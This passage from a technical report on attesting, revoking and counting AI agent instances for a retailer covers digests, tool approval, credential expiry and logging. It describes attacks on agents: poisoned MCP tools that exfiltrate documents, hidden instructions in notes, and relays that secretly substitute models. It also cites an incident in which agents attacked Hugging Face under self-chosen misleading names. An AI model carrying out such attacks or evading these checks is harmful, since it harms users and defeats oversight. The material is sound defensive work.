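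VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is fresh, so a host could reuse an old one. It also requires trusting the provider. A valid proof shows that a reply came from the provider's server in answer to a request for GPT-4o, but the provider could have used another model.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) came closest to testing the check that the retailer needs. In its November 2026 design, a program outside the model compares the model, a chosen tool and a digest of the system prompt with approved values before it lets the model run. A mismatch blocks the request. Nguyen and Husain simulated organisations whose agents worked together and ran most attacks 75 times, across five models.

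| Attack | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Add a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The 0% is especially useful because the replacement model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job, so nothing in its behaviour indicated a problem. Some of the other attacks failed without the check, but only because a model happened to refuse. The check took very little time, as ATI's complete set of controls took about 174 microseconds per request.

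The perfect scores come from a simulation of a fairly easy version of the problem. ATI identified the approved tool by the names of its module and function, so an edit that kept both names would probably go undetected. Everything ran in one process, and nothing measured the host. Nguyen and Husain also released a package that did not produce these results. It has the caller's host sign a report of the model, tools and prompt for another organisation to check, but a compromised host could falsify that report.

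The simulation also checked configurations only once, when a request first entered the group of organisations, so it didn't check agents that the request reached later. If the retailer did the same, it would check 7f3a but not its sub-agents, 81c2 and 9d40. Sub-agent 9d40 sent the email with the wrong address. Checking every sub-agent when it starts would cover that case. How often to recheck a running instance is a separate decision.

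### Memory, documents and other people's tools

A digest works well for the parts of an agent that should stay the same, but some parts change as the agent works, and others belong to somebody else.

An agent's memory can change with every conversation, so Costa could not approve a digest of it in advance. The retailer could instead check how the memory reached its present state. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents sign a record of each action and add it to a log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. The log is a tree of digests, so a checker needs only about 20 digests to confirm that a log of a million records contains a particular one. If the support agent logged each change to its memory in this way, a checker could replay the changes and compare the result with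 the instance's current memory.

Logging every change to the agent's memory would require storage and a signature for each change, and it would only prove that the history is complete. If a customer persuaded the agent to remember "this customer never needs approval for a refund", the log would contain a valid record of it. Starting each session with an empty memory is safer and requires less storage and signing, but customers would have to explain their problems again.

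Documents that change slowly are easier to check. The retailer could freeze its 300 help pages and put a digest of them in the manifest. A corrected returns deadline would then need approval, and until it was approved the agent would give customers the old one. Order records change every minute, so freezing them would make the agent useless. The retailer can log a digest of each record that an instance reads, which helps to confirm later what the model was given but doesn't stop it from acting on a false record.

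Tools that other companies run are harder to check. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which the tool's server sends the agent a description of each tool. A server can be harmless during a review and change afterwards, which security researchers call a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025) describes a tool that a user approves as "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". Its provider then changes it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload them, but keeps the same name and version number.

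*MCPThreatHive* (2026) explains that MCP has no built-in way to tie a tool's description to a digest or fixed version. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the programs that connect agents to MCP servers don't warn users when a tool's definition changes. The retailer can add this check itself by saving a digest of each description at approval and having its gateway refuse any tool whose description no longer matches. But if the courier company fixes a typo in its parcel-tracking tool's description on a Friday evening, the support agent may lose the tool until someone reviews the change on Monday.

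This check covers only the tool's description. *MCP-38* also lists attacks in which the tool's code changes behind the same interface, and no digest on the retailer's side would detect them. If the supplier allows it, the retailer could run its own copy of the tool's server from a fixed software image, but would then have to install security updates itself. That isn't possible for parcel tracking, which needs the courier's live data, so the practical protection there is to send the courier only the parcel number.

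### A hosted model that changes behind its name

When the retailer rents its model, the manifest can contain the model's name but not a digest of its weights. A dated name is better than one such as "latest", which the provider may point to a different model at any time. Even with a dated name, the retailer has to trust the provider to serve that model. It has more reason to worry if it buys through a reseller, or relay. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes how a relay can save money by answering with a smaller or compressed model while charging for the advertised one.

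Customers usually see only a model's replies. They could ask the model what it is, but its answer proves little. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods relying only on output behaviour or style often fail against realistic substitutions. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests that send many prompts and compare the replies with those of a trusted copy.

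*AgentProv* (2026) does this with the choice of tools, which suits agents well. Suppose the approved model, faced with 200 prepared complaints about late parcels, looks up the order first in 140 cases and sends an email first in 60. If the hosted model later looks up the order first in only 90 of the same cases and sends an email first in 110, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. AgentProv detected the difference in all 630 pairs of model versions that its researchers compared. The retailer would also need to know how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and it should collect a trusted set of replies for comparison on the day it approves the model.

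Substitution is harder to find when it affects only some requests. If a relay sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of 20 test prompts will reach it. Even 200 prompts would produce only about 20 substitute replies among 180 genuine ones.

Harmless changes can also look like substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* notes that a different system prompt or sampling setting can shift the same model's replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish the two. A change of settings tends to make all the replies slightly unusual, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that would be odd for the claimed model at any setting. The researchers collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services, to check the test on real providers. They report that tests allowing for the same legitimate settings had no power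 to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

A relay might also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines how a model can take on another model's identity from text already in the conversation. Its ethics statement acknowledges that relays could use the findings to hide a substitution by switching later and keeping the original model's text in the history. The support agent's sessions can last eight hours, so a test that only opens new conversations could miss a mid-session switch.

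If the retailer needs stronger evidence, it could run an open-weight model on its own hardware, include a digest of the weights in the manifest, and measure the file as it loads. Otsuka and colleagues propose a framework that goes further by putting a digest of the model's parameters into the agent's identity, so changing the model invalidates the identity. Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a local model in protected hardware takes up to 1.3 times as long. The retailer would also have to buy or rent suitable machines, and might have to accept a less capable model.

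Cryptographic proofs can show, without relying on trusted hardware, that a particular model produced a particular output. They are far too slow for checking agent instances. Grigor and colleagues put the time they take at 100 to 10,000 times the model's normal running time. Proving an output of a network with only 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds.

### From a matching digest to a safe instance

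Suppose the gateway and the hardware both confirm digest 9f3c for instance 7f3a at 15:00. The match is not enough to authorise the instance, because it covers only one of the four conditions for authorisation. A surplus instance or a restored copy can also have the right digest.

The approved configuration may also be a bad one. At 11:59, version 7 matched its approved digest and could issue refunds. Comparing digests can't reveal a mistake Costa made when approving it. Approved safety software can also be flawed. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A proof that the guardrail ran is accurate even when the guardrail misses unsafe content, so they warn against presenting such a proof as evidence of safety.

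An approved agent can also do harm because of what it reads. Nguyen and Husain tested an attack that hides an instruction in notes the agent will consult. Their system stopped 51% of these attacks with no defences and only 52% with every blocking check switched on, because the attack doesn't change the model, tools or system prompt. Every digest would still match even if the agent followed the attacker's instruction.

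Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually authorised steps can add up to a result that nobody approved. The sub-agent that emailed one customer's address to another used only approved tools, and its configuration could have been exactly the one Costa had signed.

To catch this, the retailer has to check actions as well as configurations. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) does this with AEGIS, a system for AI agents on supercomputing clusters. AEGIS derives limits on behaviour from the authorised job, then attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. A similar system at the retailer could stop a support instance that suddenly read 5,000 orders. It would stop the misdirected email only if someone had written a rule that the recipient must be the customer who placed the order.

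## When to check: at each change, on a schedule and by expiry

A digest that matches at 15:00 may no longer match at 15:05, so the retailer has to decide when to check again. It could check whenever something changes, which is fast as long as somebody reports the change. It could check every hour, which also finds unreported changes but leaves gaps between checks. Or it could give each instance access that expires, so the instance must pass the check again to keep working.

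### How long a mismatch can last

Suppose a developer puts the refund tool back in a live session, and the retailer compares every instance with the registry every hour, on the hour. The developer could do this at any minute, so the next scan is up to 60 minutes away, or 30 on average. The scan detects the mismatch only if it still exists by then. A scan catches an instance that runs for ten minutes only if the instance starts in the ten minutes before the hour, so hourly scans miss five in six such instances.

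| Time between scans | Average delay for a lasting mismatch | Longest delay | Chance of missing a 10-minute instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 99% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 83% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0% |

These figures assume a perfect scanner. If each hourly scan had only an 80% chance of noticing the mismatch, the average delay would be 45 minutes. Even with a perfect scanner, scanning at a random minute within each hour raises the average delay to 35 minutes and the maximum to almost two hours. But an agent that runs for the same ten minutes of every hour then has only about a 23% chance of escaping eight scans in a row.

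Messages sent at the moment of a change are much faster, but some may not arrive. If a company tells 10,000 instances to restart and the network loses 1% of the messages, 100 instances keep running the old configuration until some other check finds them. Sending every message again would leave about one stale instance if the losses were random, but all 100 if those instances were behind the same broken link. The company could ask each instance to confirm its restart. But if the network also loses 1% of the confirmations, another 99 instances will restart without being confirmed. That would leave 199 unconfirmed instances, about half of them running the new configuration.

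With hourly scans as well as messages, the 100 stale instances would stay stale for 30 minutes on average, or 50 instance-hours in total. With scans alone, all 10,000 would wait for the next scan, for a total of 5,000 instance-hours. arc42's *Reconciliation Loops*, a page from a software architecture project, recommends combining the two because a missed message then delays the correction but doesn't prevent it.

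Sending messages twice doesn't help if nobody raised the event. For example, if a model provider switches models without announcing it, only a scheduled test could reveal the change.

### Changes that should trigger a check

Agent Axiom's *Handbook for Agent Registry and Inventory Operations*, a practitioner's guide, recommends checking the registry at every rollout update, high-risk change review, retirement and replacement. It also recommends regular inventory reviews, and a check after any incident review that finds hidden agents or stale records. The handbook gives no data to support this advice. The retailer needs to check on more occasions than these to cover running instances as well as the registry.

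| Change | Who or what can report it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new version, or new instructions | The release system | Every instance of the agent, and every agent that lists it as a sub-agent |
| A new tool, a missing tool or a different tool description | The gateway | The tool list in each live session |
| A different model | The provider, if it gives notice | The model name in each request, and the replies to prepared test prompts |
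| A different permission or key | The identity service | Whether a test call that needs the old permission now fails |
| The owner leaves or changes jobs | Staff records | Whether the registry names a new owner who has accepted the role |
| A restart after a failure, or a restored snapshot | The orchestrator or the host | The instance's version and identity, and the total against the limit |
| A new host, or new rules about location | The orchestrator or the legal team | Where each instance is running |
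| An approval reaches its end date | The registry | Whether anything still runs under that approval |
| The end of an incident | Whoever led the response | The whole inventory, and every emergency change |

The check at the end of an incident is easy to forget. During the response, staff may have widened a permission, raised the limit on instances or restored a snapshot. The check should confirm that they have reversed the temporary changes and that the instances they stopped haven't started again.

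Checks after routine events have to be quick. If a data centre failure restarts all 450 European instances within a minute, the retailer can check each one's version and identity as it starts and leave the slower comparison with other sources until the next scan.

Some mismatches need a person to look at them. Agent Axiom suggests a short weekly review to check, for example, whether any production agent is missing from the monitoring data, or whether an agent the company is phasing out still has a working identity.

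### How Kubernetes keeps comparing

Kubernetes uses programs called controllers to keep a system in line with its declaration. Each controller runs in a continuous loop. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off until it is right.

In one pass of the loop for the support agent in Europe, the controller might read the declaration, which specifies 450 copies of version 8, find 447 running and request three more. Other parts of Kubernetes choose machines for the new copies and start them. The controller then records the new state and begins again.

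The controller doesn't need a complete history to do this. If an operator changes the number of copies from three to five and then to four, the controller works only towards four, as GoLinuxCloud's *The Kubernetes Reconcile Loop Explained* illustrates. Engineers call this "level-triggered" control. A controller that crashes and misses messages can recover by checking what is running now. According to Kubernetes, the system may never reach a stable state, because instances keep starting, failing and ending. An auditor therefore shouldn't wait for the system to settle before counting them.

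However, the loop checks instances only against the declaration, which may not match the registry. If an engineer changes the declaration back to version 7, the controller will restore the refund tool on every instance. The retailer therefore needs a second loop that compares each declaration with the registry and raises an alarm if they differ.

Controllers also ignore instances that aren't theirs. Kubernetes uses labels to stop one controller from deleting what another created. If someone started a support agent by hand without the usual labels, the controller would still find its 450 copies and leave the extra one running.

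Two programs can also set conflicting versions of what to run. arc42 recommends that only one controller manage each setting. Otherwise a release tool could set the version to 8 while an old script kept setting it back to 7, and a scan might find either version depending on when it ran.

### Passing a revocation to another company

A loop inside the retailer's systems can't end a session at another company. Suppose the retailer's payment provider checks instance 7f3a's credential at 11:58 and then opens its own eight-hour session for the instance. If the retailer withdraws 7f3a's access at 12:05, the provider won't know unless someone tells it. Until 2025 there was no global standard for sending that kind of notice. According to *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time security alerts* (Knowles, 2025), systems that relied on another organisation's login couldn't send security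 updates after a user had signed in, which could leave sessions exposed for days or weeks.

In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved a set of standards for such updates. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how cooperating organisations exchange the messages. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM outline how the recipient (the "receiver") subscribes to a stream of certain events and either collects them or has the sender (the "transmitter") push them.

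*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages and covers "human or robotic users". If instance 7f3a's session were revoked, the retailer's identity service would send a "session revoked" event that identifies the session and gives the time of the revocation. The payment provider would check the signature, find the session and end it. The message also shows when the sender issued it, which is 168 seconds after the revocation in the specification's samples. Those values are only examples, but an auditor could use the two times in a real message to measure the delay between revocation and issue.

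An event can also describe a group of sessions, such as all those matching a particular user and device. Revoking "support-agent" would cut off every instance, as revoking a shared credential would, so the retailer has to specify which instance to revoke.

Other event types report a changed credential, a changed claim in a token (such as a user's role), or a new risk level. None is specifically for a change of model, tools or instructions. If the retailer put the agent's version number in its tokens, it could report a new version as a changed claim, but both companies would have to agree on how the receiver should respond.

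The standard also has a "session presented" event, which a service sends to report that it has just seen a particular session. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale suggest using these events to build an inventory of live sessions. The retailer could use them to find a session that 7f3a still has open at the payment provider after its process has ended.

All this works only if the other company takes part and the stream is working. A broken stream looks the same as one with no events to report. The *FAQs* from SailPoint, an identity company, cover its receiver for these signals and recommend sending a verification event when real events are rare. Oswal and Cadeddu's own verifier failed silently for fifty days, and they concluded that its health signal had relied on the absence of reported problems instead of proof that the verifier was working.

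### Making access run out

Expiry works even if a revocation message never arrives. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, credentials last for minutes, and the system revokes access by not issuing a new one. Nobody has to find dormant sessions, because they need a new credential when they resume.

The identity service has to repeat its check at each renewal. If it renews access for any program that presents the old credential, a stale instance can keep renewing indefinitely. For the support agent, the service should get the latest measured digest from the gateway and refuse to renew if that digest doesn't match an approved version.

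The lifetime is a compromise. This table assumes 1,000 instances that renew halfway through each credential's life, as SPIRE normally does.

| Credential lifetime | Longest a stale instance keeps access | Outage that starts cutting off good instances | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 24,000 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2,000 |

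When the retailer stops renewing 15-minute credentials, each instance keeps its access for another 7.5 to 15 minutes, or a little over 11 on average. Stopping renewals is therefore too slow for an emergency.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system also checks a stop switch each time an agent asks to act, so a revocation takes effect at the next action. The check has to be very fast because every request waits for it. The system refuses all requests if it can't reach the service that authorises them, so an outage of that service stops every agent the system governs. They think this is the right choice for a security control. For a support agent that mostly tells people where their parcels are, the retailer might reasonably apply the immediate check only to refunds and changes of address, and rely on expiry for order lookups.

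### One change from registration to sign-off

Suppose the retailer had used all three methods to withdraw the refund tool, and each of its 1,000 instances had its own credential that expired after 15 minutes. The change could have gone like this.

1. **11:45, register the new version.** Costa approves version 8 from noon and sets the approval of version 7 to end at noon.
2. **12:00, stop new starts of the old version.** Engineers change the declarations in all three regions to version 8. They also update the nightly job, any program that requests version 7 by number, and any agent that lists version 7 as a sub-agent.
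3. **12:02, tell running instances to restart.** The release system lists 1,000 instances and sends each one a message. An instance finishes its current step, saves the conversation and ends. Its replacement loads version 8 and confirms.
4. **12:05, renew credentials only for version 8.** By now 980 instances have confirmed and 20 are silent.
5. **12:20, let the last old credential expire.** An instance could have renewed just before 12:05, so the 15 minutes run from then and not from noon.
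6. **12:20, list again.** The retailer uses the orchestrators, the hosts and the gateway's measured digests. It doesn't rely on the 980 confirmations, because an instance could confirm version 8 and still have the wrong tools.
7. **12:45, sign off.** Costa signs a record of the times, the counts and the explanation for each silent instance.

Engineers have to update the declarations before they stop any old instances, because a controller replaces any instance that someone deletes (LearnKube, *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?*).

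Confirmation from 98% of the instances by 12:05 isn't enough to sign off, because the other 2% aren't a random sample. An instance that has lost its connection or run into a fault is more likely to fail to confirm and also more likely to be stale. The second listing might look like this.

| Silent instances | What the retailer finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | They ended normally before the message arrived, and the orchestrators logged the times | Closes them |
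| 5 | They restarted on version 8, but their confirmations went missing | Accepts them, using the gateway's digests |
| 3 | They are still running version 7, with expired credentials | Stops them by force |
| 2 | Their host suspended them, with their sessions saved | Moves the sessions to version 8 before anyone resumes them |
| 1 | The first listing counted the same instance twice | Corrects the original total to 999 |
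| 1 | It was on a host that nobody can reach | Keeps it open as an exception |

Fourteen of the 20 were harmless, but the retailer couldn't have told which ones from their failure to respond. The unreachable host may have lost power, or it may have lost only its connection to the orchestrator while the instance keeps running. Costa can sign off the change if the record names that instance, assigns someone to find the host, and sets a time for the next attempt. The orchestrator may also have already started a replacement, so the total could exceed the limit if the host comes back.

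The 550 dormant sessions received no message because they had no process to receive one. The retailer should treat each resumption as a new start and check the version before issuing a credential. Any session pinned to version 7 would need the same change as the two suspended ones.

Until 12:20, a version 7 instance could still have paid a refund. The retailer could have prevented that by also blocking refunds at the payment service at noon. It would still have had to replace the old instances, because they might have kept promising customers refunds they could no longer pay.

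### Two valid versions at once, and rollbacks

Most changes are less urgent, and moving every instance at once would expose every customer to a mistake in the new version. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends deploying agents in phases and increasing their access and autonomy with each phase. Suppose the retailer introduces version 9 on 50 instances at 10:00, on 250 at noon and on all 1,000 by 15:00. Sessions already in progress may stay on version 8 until 23:00.

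During the rollout, an instance on either version can be legitimate. If 400 instances were on version 9 at 12:30, more than anyone had approved, each would still pass a check that only tests for version 8 or 9. The registry entry therefore needs the planned number of instances for each phase as well as the time the overlap ends.

Samples are also unreliable in the early phases. When 5% of instances are on version 9, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A full listing avoids this. The retailer should also decide whether replacements may start before the old instances stop. If it starts 50 replacements at a time before stopping the old instances, as many as 1,050 could run for a few minutes, so the registry needs either a temporary allowance for the extra 50 or an instruction to stop the old ones first.

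A rollback reverses a change that has gone wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends keeping a way to return to "known-good agent behaviours". But the previous version may be one the retailer deliberately withdrew. Suppose version 8 starts giving wrong delivery dates at 2 a.m. An engineer rolls it back, and the release tool restores version 7 along with its refund tool. The controllers act only on the new declaration, so they start 1,000 copies. Version 7's digest matches an entry that Costa once signed, so a check that looks only for a valid signature would pass every copy.

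To prevent this, the registry has to distinguish replaced versions from withdrawn ones, and the release tool has to check a version's status before restoring it. Agent Axiom's handbook separates deprecated agents, which new rollouts should avoid, from retired ones, whose identities the company has revoked. The handbook lists a retired configuration in a live run as a warning sign. Restoring the registry from last week's backup could cause the same problem, because the backup would still list version 7 as approved.

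Blocking the rollback doesn't fix the delivery dates, and an engineer under pressure at two in the morning may look for a way around the block. The retailer could prepare a safe fallback, such as version 7 without the refund tool, with its own version number and approval. The engineer could then restore it without waking Costa.

### What expiry cannot stop

An expired credential makes a difference only when an instance has to present it. The three version 7 instances still running at 12:20 could no longer open a new connection to the order system, but they could still read and change files on their own machines. Expiry also doesn't affect a laptop clone that works from downloaded data and never needed the retailer's credential. NIST suggests hardened environments or strict sandboxes to limit what an agent on a local machine can reach, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*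 (2026).

A service also has to check a certificate's expiry date. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, an attacker presented a genuine but expired certificate. The system stopped every attempt when it checked the date, but only 54% when it didn't, and those only because the model happened to refuse.

Some services check a certificate's expiry date only when a connection opens. If the order system does this, an instance that connects at 12:19 and keeps the connection open could still be looking up orders at 17:00, after its certificate has expired. To prevent this, the service has to close the connection when the certificate expires or check the date again at each request.

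An instance can also use one credential to get another that lasts longer. If it uses its certificate to get a one-hour access token at 12:19, it keeps access until 13:19. The retailer should either limit the token to the certificate's remaining lifetime or wait out the longer period before signing off. It can test this limit and the date check by presenting an expired certificate, and a token obtained with it, to each service every week. If a service accepts either, expiry isn't protecting the retailer there.

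## Logging and counting in large deployments

When the retailer withdrew its refund tool, its staff could investigate the 20 instances that hadn't confirmed a restart one by one. Staff can't do that in larger deployments. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. If 2% of those agents had also failed to confirm a restart, staff would have had 600 instances to investigate. At that size, programs have to write and compare the records, and the count is only as accurate as those records.

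### Seven records for each instance

| Record | What it holds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The instance's identifier, the time, the host, and who or what requested it | The instance never enters the count |
| Parent | The identifier of the instance that started it, if any | Nobody can tell which request produced a surplus sub-agent |
| Configuration digest | The digest, who measured it and when | The total is right, but the split between versions 7 and 8 is a guess |
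| Credential issue | Which credential went to which instance, and when it expires | A refund in the payment service's log can't be traced to an instance |
| Sign of life | The time of the latest message or action | A crashed instance still counts as running |
| Change | What changed during the session, who changed it, and the new digest | An instance keeps its old label after someone adds a tool |
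| End | The time, the reason, and which system noticed | The instance stays in the count for ever |

Each record should carry both the time the event happened and the time the log received it. If an end record for 14:59 arrives at 15:03, the retailer can see that its 15:00 count was one too high. The retailer also learns how late its records tend to be, and so how long to wait before trusting a count.

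The platform has to assign agent identifiers, because names that agents choose for themselves can mislead investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents had chosen their own names, and the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI.

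The reason an agent instance stopped is easy to leave out of a log because it doesn't affect the total count. Wijk and colleagues didn't know why a large share of the agents in two batches, which had started at different times, all stopped early on 12 July. A field with values such as "finished", "time limit", "stopped by an operator" and "host failed" might have told them.

Credential records help only if each instance has its own credential. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities.

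### What OpenTelemetry covers

Many engineering teams already collect data on their agents through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic record is the *span*, which gives the start and end of one operation and the larger operation it belonged to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and using a tool. In April 2026 the document still had the status "Development".

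According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the span for creating an agent typically describes the creation of an agent on a remote service. It therefore usually doesn't record the start of an instance. The retailer might produce one such span when it sets up the support agent, and none for the 1,000 instances that follow. The span for invoking an agent is closer to a start record, but it covers a single call, so an instance that answers five messages could produce five of them.

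Counting conversation identifiers doesn't give the number of instances either. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, uses them to group all the activity in one conversation. The retailer's 150 sub-agents work inside other instances' sessions, so counting conversations would give 850 instances instead of 1,000.

The conventions have fields for an agent's identifier and name, and version 1.40 added one for the agent's version. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that these fields serve a developer who wants to know which build ran. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent and under what limits, and the conventions don't cover that.

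Relying on ordinary tracing systems can make a live count of agent instances inaccurate. Software normally sends a span, the record of a single operation, when the operation ends, so an eight-hour task may not appear for eight hours. Many operators also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. Keeping one in ten is enough to measure how fast an agent replies, but it would lose 90% of the starts and ends.

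The format may also vary within a company. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software that already produces an older version of the format should keep doing so unless operators choose the newest experimental version. A search for the new field names could therefore miss all the agents of a team that hasn't switched. In August 2026, the monitoring vendor OpenObserve still described the agent conventions as evolving.

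The retailer could use OpenTelemetry to record each instance's parent, tool calls and signs of life, and add its own field for the configuration digest. OpenTelemetry's general conventions also include a field for identifying a running copy of a service, and that field could hold "7f3a". The orchestrator should record every start and end, without sampling.

### Adding starts and subtracting ends

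With those records, the retailer can keep a ledger:

running now = running before + starts − ends

If 1,000 support instances are running at noon, and the log shows 260 starts and 255 ends in the next hour, 1,005 should be running at one o'clock. Getting this number doesn't require searching every machine, but every lost record makes it wrong, and the errors build up.

Suppose 100,000 instances start each day, most of them short-lived sub-agents, and the log loses 0.2% of the end records. Each day, 200 instances that no longer exist stay in the ledger. After five days, the ledger shows 2,000 instances when only 1,000 are running. If the orchestrator uses the ledger to enforce the limit of 1,000, it will start refusing genuine instances on the first day.

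Lost start records have the opposite effect, because the ledger subtracts an instance it never added. If the log also lost 0.2% of the starts, the two errors would cancel out and the total would look right every day. The retailer should therefore keep a list of identifiers instead of a total. The list would show about 200 entries a day that never closed, and about 200 ends that match no start. It also avoids counting repeated end messages more than once, because the program can remove 7f3a only once, whereas a total would go down each time.

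Numbering the records lets the retailer detect lost ones. If the European orchestrator's records skip from 5,120 to 5,122, record 5,121 is missing, and the retailer can ask the orchestrator to resend it.

A maximum instance lifetime limits the damage from losses that nobody repairs. If no instance can run for more than eight hours, the ledger can close any entry older than that. At the rates above, the number of open entries for instances that no longer exist would level off at about 65. Closing an entry after ten minutes without a sign of life would reduce that number to one or two, but it might also close entries for instances that were still running.

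### Slow, cut off or dead

Suppose instance 7f3a sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and the last one arrived at 15:04:00. By 15:06:00, four are overdue. The instance may be slow because its host is overloaded, it may have crashed, or a failed network link may have cut it off from the monitor while it continues answering customers and sending email. The monitor can't tell which of these has happened from the missing heartbeats alone.

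If there is no upper limit on how long a message can take, a distant observer can't be sure that an instance is dead, no matter how long the observer waits. A message from a slow instance may eventually arrive, but an instance that is cut off can stay silent for as long as the link is down.

The monitor therefore needs a cutoff after which it treats silence as suspicious. This table assumes that 30,000 instances each send a heartbeat message every 30 seconds and that the network loses 1% of messages at random.

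| Missed messages in a row | Time before suspicion | Healthy instances suspected per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | About 860,000 |
| 2 | 1 minute | About 8,600 |
| 3 | 90 seconds | 86 |
| 4 | 2 minutes | About 1 |

Waiting for a fourth missed message before flagging an instance greatly reduces false alarms only if messages are lost independently, and real losses aren't. If the link to Europe fails for three minutes, all 450 European instances miss six messages in a row, and the monitor will flag every one of them. When many instances stop reporting in the same second, the cause is usually a shared host or link, so the monitor should group its alarms by host and by link.

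A second source can sometimes resolve the doubt. If the gateway passed a request from 7f3a at 15:05:40, the instance was alive then, even if its messages did not arrive. Busy agents produce such evidence often. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Spread over 30,000 agents, that is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. Idle instances make no decisions, so they still need to send separate messages.

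If each of 30,000 instances sends one of these messages every 30 seconds, the total is 86.4 million a day, more than twice the number of decisions Anthropic's agents made. The ledger needs only the latest message from each instance and can discard the rest.

If no source can confirm whether instance 7f3a is running or has ended, the ledger should list it as "silent". Counting it as either would hide the uncertainty from anyone who later reads the total.

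### Listing 30,000 instances

The retailer can correct its ledger with a fresh listing, but a listing of a large deployment takes time. A platform usually returns long lists in pages, for example 300 pages of 100 instances. For Anthropic's 30,000 agents, assume that reading all 300 pages takes two minutes and that an agent runs for 30 minutes on average. Neither value comes from Anthropic. If the number running is steady, then:

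starts per minute = instances running / average life in minutes = 30,000 / 30 = 1,000

The same number end each minute. While a program reads the list, 2,000 instances start and 2,000 end.

| Assumed average life | Starts per minute | Starts during a two-minute listing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 hours | About 63 | 125 |

The first page shows the deployment at the start of the two minutes and the last page shows it at the end, so the full list doesn't show the deployment at any single moment. The error in the total depends on the order of the list. If the oldest instances come first, the program reads the newest ones last and catches nearly all the new starts, but it also counts about 1,000 instances that have ended since it read them, so it reports about 31,000. If the newest come first, it misses the new starts and reports about 29,000.

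If the list is ordered by random identifiers, it includes about 1,000 instances that have already ended and omits about 1,000 that are running. These errors cancel, so the total is still about 30,000, but anyone using the list to check for version 7 could miss some of the instances running it.

Reading the list in pages can also miss instances that ran the whole time. If ten of the first hundred instances end before a program requests "items 101 to 200", the rest move up ten places and the program misses the ten that moved onto the first page. Requesting "the next 100 after identifier 3e91" avoids this. Some orchestrators, including Kubernetes, can serve all the pages from one saved version of their records, which also keeps the list from mixing records from different moments. Even then, the records may be slightly behind the actual state of the machines.

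It's often easier to count the instances that were running at a past moment than those running now. At 15:10, the retailer can select every instance in its ledger that had started by 15:00 and hadn't ended by then. The ten-minute delay gives late records time to arrive. The count relies on the hosts' clocks. At 1,000 starts a minute, a clock error of one second across the platform puts about 17 starts and 17 ends on the wrong side of the 15:00 cutoff. In the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct timestamps and warn that these may be slightly wrong.

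Checking every configuration at this scale also produces false alarms. If the comparison wrongly reports a mismatch for 0.1% of instances, again an assumed rate, one sweep of 30,000 instances raises 30 false alarms, and hourly sweeps raise 720 a day. Investigating the false alarms from one sweep would take five hours at ten minutes each. If three instances really were stale, staff would have to identify them among 33 alarms.

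Measuring the flagged instances again a minute later removes most of the false alarms. If the errors were independent, only 0.1% of the 30 would fail twice, which is about one false alarm every 33 sweeps. An error with a lasting cause, such as two programs writing line endings differently before computing the digest, would recur at every check until somebody fixed the cause.

People can review only a tiny part of the records that a deployment of this size leaves. Mint reported that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 reach a human. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Checking start records and digests is far simpler than judging what an agent was trying to do, so ordinary programs can do it.

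### Taking a consistent snapshot

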